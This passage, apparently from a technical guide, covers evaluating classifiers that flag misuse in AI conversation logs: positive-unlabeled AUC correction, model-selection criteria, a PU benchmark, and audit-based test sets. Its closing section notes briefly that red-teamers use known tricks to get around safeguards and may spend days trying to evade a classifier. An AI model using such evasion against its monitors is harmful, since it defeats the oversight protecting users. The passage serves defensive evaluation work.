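If the log's classifier has a true AUC of 0.99, its measured AUC is 0.9897, so the correction is too small to matter. In a filtered queue with a hidden rate of 20%, a measured AUC of 0.89 corresponds to a true AUC of about 0.99. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured AUC of only 0.90, so a developer who didn't know about the correction might spend months trying to improve a nearly perfect classifier.

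An error in ρ can do more harm than leaving out the correction. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* reports tests on 12 data sets, each repeated 50 times. In one set of banking records, 9.5% of the unlabeled examples were positive, and all the labels were correct. The table shows the average error in the AUC for that set and for a set of measurements of concrete with 41.9% positives.

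| Data set | No correction | Corrected with the true rate | Corrected with an estimated rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking records | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.088 to 0.115 |
| Concrete | 0.255 | 0.117 to 0.122 | 0.060 to 0.068 |

The ranges cover two correction methods. One applies the formula above, and the other corrects the true and false positive rates at every threshold and then recalculates the area.

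For the banking records, the estimates were off by about 24 percentage points on average. An estimate of 33% instead of 9.5% would turn the measured AUC of 0.842 into an impossible 1.01, which the experimenters would have cut to 1. The true AUC was 0.884, so the error would be 0.116, close to the worst result in the table. The paper's conclusion that corrected measures were "uniformly more accurate" therefore doesn't hold for this data set. The paper sensibly advises reporting the uncorrected figures alongside the corrected ones.

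The concrete results look odd because the estimated rate worked better than the true one. The reference figure came from a classifier trained on the true classes, so part of the error may reflect a real difference between the two classifiers. An overestimate of the rate could have hidden that difference by inflating the AUC.

### Why a stable AUC says little about precision

AUC gives every benign conversation equal weight, but precision depends on the few that score above the threshold. If security puzzles became popular and moved 0.5% of the log's benign conversations to the top of the ranking, AUC would fall by at most 0.005, from 0.99 to 0.985. But the classifier would raise almost 50,000 more false alarms, and its precision would drop from 48% to 8%.

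AUC also fails to show changes in the amount of misuse. When the hidden rate halved in the earlier campaign example, precision fell from 48% to 32%, but the true AUC wouldn't change and the measured AUC would rise by less than 0.0002. A dashboard that tracks only AUC would show nothing wrong in either case. The flag rate would reveal the first problem because it would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

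### Choosing a model without benign examples

Training usually produces several candidate models with different settings, and the developer has to pick one. Lee and Liu, in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, proposed a criterion proportional to precision times the true positive rate. Substituting the formula for precision gives

precision · true positive rate = ρ · (true positive rate)² / flag rate

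Since ρ is the same for every candidate, the developer can leave it out and choose the model with the highest (true positive rate)² / flag rate. The table compares three thresholds for the log's classifier, using figures from earlier examples.

| True positive rate | Flag rate | Lee and Liu's criterion | Precision at ρ = 0.06% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.033% | 757 | 91% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 640 | 48% |
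| 90% | 0.25% | 319 | 21% |

Flagging everything would score only 1. The criterion is highest for the first row, but a developer who considers a miss far worse than a false alarm might still choose the third. The criterion works best for comparing models with similar flag rates, after the developer has decided how to weigh misses against false alarms.

Other criteria have the same purpose. Wang and colleagues recommend one based on accuracy and another based on AUC. The first, proxy accuracy, is

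2π · true positive rate + share of all traffic not flagged

Proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks models in the same order. However, the weight it gives to misuse depends on π. Over all traffic, the log's classifier flags 13,196 conversations, so its proxy accuracy is 0.16% + 99.868%, or 100.028%. A model that flags nothing gets 100%. If the developer believes that detection finds half of all misuse, so that π is 0.08%, the classifier's proxy accuracy drops to 99.996%, which is lower than that of the model that flags nothing.

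The second criterion, proxy AUC, is the measured AUC from the previous formula. The developer can calculate it without knowing π, and under SCAR it ranks models in the same order as the true AUC, given enough data.

All three criteria can pick the wrong model when detection finds some kinds of misuse more often than others. In the earlier example with two types of misuse, type A (open requests) makes up 94% of labels and type B (work split into small tasks) makes up 79% of hidden misuse. Suppose two models have the same flag rate:

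| | Type A caught | Type B caught | Labeled misuse caught | Hidden misuse caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First model | 90% | 10% | 85% | 27% |
| Second model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Lee and Liu's criterion is almost 50% higher for the first model, even though that model would miss 4,400 of the 6,000 hidden conversations and the second would miss 1,800.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had tested PU methods under inconsistent conditions, often using confirmed negatives to choose the settings. A developer without confirmed negatives can't choose settings that way, so its results could be worse than the published ones.

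The 17 methods include unbiased and non-negative risk estimation, methods that look for reliable negatives, and methods that try to model unequal detection. The four data sets are CIFAR-10, ImageNette (larger photographs), USPS (handwritten digits), and Letter (printed letters). Each has two versions, with different classes counted as positive.

Wang and colleagues trained each method on three random splits of the data, with ten random combinations of settings for each. They then chose among the resulting models by proxy accuracy, proxy AUC or oracle accuracy. Oracle accuracy is measured on the true classes, and they include it only for comparison.

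The next table shows how the winner changed across photograph tasks. "Adjusted" means that Wang and colleagues added the labeled positives back to the unlabeled set, as described earlier.

| Task | Highest accuracy, chosen by proxy accuracy | Highest AUC, chosen by proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first version | Dist-PU, adjusted: 87.1% | Dist-PU, adjusted: 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, second version | PUSB, adjusted: 79.1% | GLWS: 0.881 |
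| ImageNette, first version | P3MIX-C: 78.8% | CVIR: 0.883 |
| ImageNette, second version | CVIR: 76.6% | GLWS: 0.866 |

A different method had the highest accuracy on each of the four tasks. Adjusted Dist-PU ranked first on the first task but was among the five lowest on the last, with 60.4%. Many of the leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On the second CIFAR-10 task, for example, the top two methods were 0.1 percentage points apart.

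On the first CIFAR-10 task, choosing settings by proxy accuracy, which doesn't require the true classes, lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points compared with choosing them by oracle accuracy. This held for every method except the one from *Beyond Myopia*, whose collapse to chance level was described earlier.

Proxy AUC was less reliable for choosing a model that had to make yes-or-no decisions. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the selected versions of the P3MIX-E method had an average AUC of 0.926 but an accuracy of 50%, because they flagged every image. On ImageNette, the selected versions of another method, VPU, had an AUC of 0.824 but flagged almost nothing. A developer who selects a model this way has to set the threshold for flagging separately.

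The benchmark also shows that the one-sample problem described earlier, which Wang and colleagues call internal label shift, gets worse as more positives are labeled. The six two-sample methods they examined generally became less accurate with more labeled positives, even though more labels should help. If half of all examples are positive, labeling 20% of the positives leaves an unlabeled set that is 44% positive, while labeling 80% leaves one that is 17% positive. A method that assumes the unlabeled set is 50% positive makes a larger error in the second case.

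On the first ImageNette task, adding the labels back raised the accuracy of all six methods but lowered the AUC of three. Some of the benefit therefore came from a better threshold, not better ranking. This fits the earlier finding that a wrong rate mainly moves the threshold.

These results are only a rough guide for misuse detection. Half of the classes in every data set were positive, and the experimenters chose at random which positives to label, so SCAR held by design. Wang and colleagues also treat estimating π as out of scope and acknowledge that their data sets are fairly small.

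In *PU-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight data sets, varying the share of positives that were labeled and the bias in how those positives were selected. This design is closer to a developer's situation, but Wang and colleagues point out that it assumes a validation set with true labels, which a developer would first have to build.

### Building a test set from audited traffic

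The most direct remedy is to have reviewers label a sample of real traffic, which supplies the missing benign examples. Measuring performance on this sample requires neither SCAR nor an estimate of ρ, provided that every conversation had a known chance of selection and the reviewers judge correctly.

The earlier rules for splitting data by time and actor and for weighting each conversation by its chance of selection also apply here. The developer should also store the policy version with each decision. Reviewers should judge conversations without seeing the classifier's score, because a high score might influence them.

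A sample of this kind measures precision much better than it measures the true positive rate. Take the earlier audit plan, with about 400 reviews of flagged conversations and 8,700 of unflagged ones. The flagged part pins precision down to between about 43% and 53%. The true positive rate also depends on how much misuse reviewers find in the unflagged part, where each case counts as about 1,150 conversations:

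| Misuse found among 8,700 unflagged conversations | Estimated true positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 58% |

Any of these results could easily occur if the true rate were 80%. The developer can combine several months of audits to get a steadier estimate, if neither the traffic nor the classifier has changed much.

The test set is hard to reuse for a new classifier because the old classifier's flags determined which conversations were likely to enter it. If the new classifier flags one benign conversation in the test set that the old one didn't, its estimated false alarms rise by 1,150, so a good classifier can look terrible by chance.

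To choose between two classifiers, the developer can instead review only the conversations on which they disagree. Suppose each classifier flags 9,996 unlabeled conversations, of which 8,000 are flagged by both and 1,996 by that classifier alone. Reviewers read 200 of the conversations flagged only by the first classifier and find 120 cases of misuse, then read 200 flagged only by the second and find 80. The first classifier therefore catches about 400 more misuse conversations, with a margin of error of about 190. Because both flag the same number of conversations, it also raises about 400 fewer false alarms. The comparison takes 400 reviews and doesn't require searching the unflagged traffic, because misuse that both classifiers miss doesn't affect the difference between them.

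### Why known cases and red-team prompts can flatter a classifier

Many developers test their classifiers on cases from past investigations and on prompts from red-teamers, because these sources provide many examples of misuse at little cost. Testing on either can overstate the share of real misuse that a classifier catches.

Past cases include only misuse that existing detectors could find. In the table of two misuse types, the first model catches 85% of these cases but only 27% of hidden misuse. Near-copies of training conversations can inflate the measured catch rate further.

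Red-team prompts have a different bias. A tester often puts the whole harmful request in one conversation and may use a well-known trick for getting around safeguards. A classifier can learn to detect the trick instead of the harmful request. It would then do well on the test but miss a plainly worded harmful request or a project spread over several weeks.

Many test prompts ask for things the model would refuse anyway. Suppose the model refuses 850 of 1,000 red-team prompts by itself, and the classifier flags 840 of those 850 and 60 of the other 150. The classifier catches 90% of the prompts overall, but only 40% of those that would have produced a harmful answer. The developer should report separate catch rates for the prompts the model refuses and the prompts it answers.

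The bias can also go the other way. Skilled testers may spend days looking for a way past a classifier, while an ordinary scammer may not try to hide anything. In that case, the classifier catches a larger share of real fraud than of red-team prompts.

The benign half of a prepared test set needs as much care as the harmful half. Such sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% on a balanced set, but its precision would be below 5% on the log's unlabeled traffic, where misuse is much rarer. If the harmless prompts are all about recipes and travel plans, the test also underestimates the false positive rate on traffic that includes security research and fraud prevention.

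Prepared prompts are still useful for checking that a new version hasn't stopped catching something the old one caught. They can also cover misuse too rare to appear in an audit of practical size, such as attempts to build biological weapons. The developer should keep results separate for each kind of misuse and source of prompts, because their average depends on how many prompts of each kind someone happened to write.
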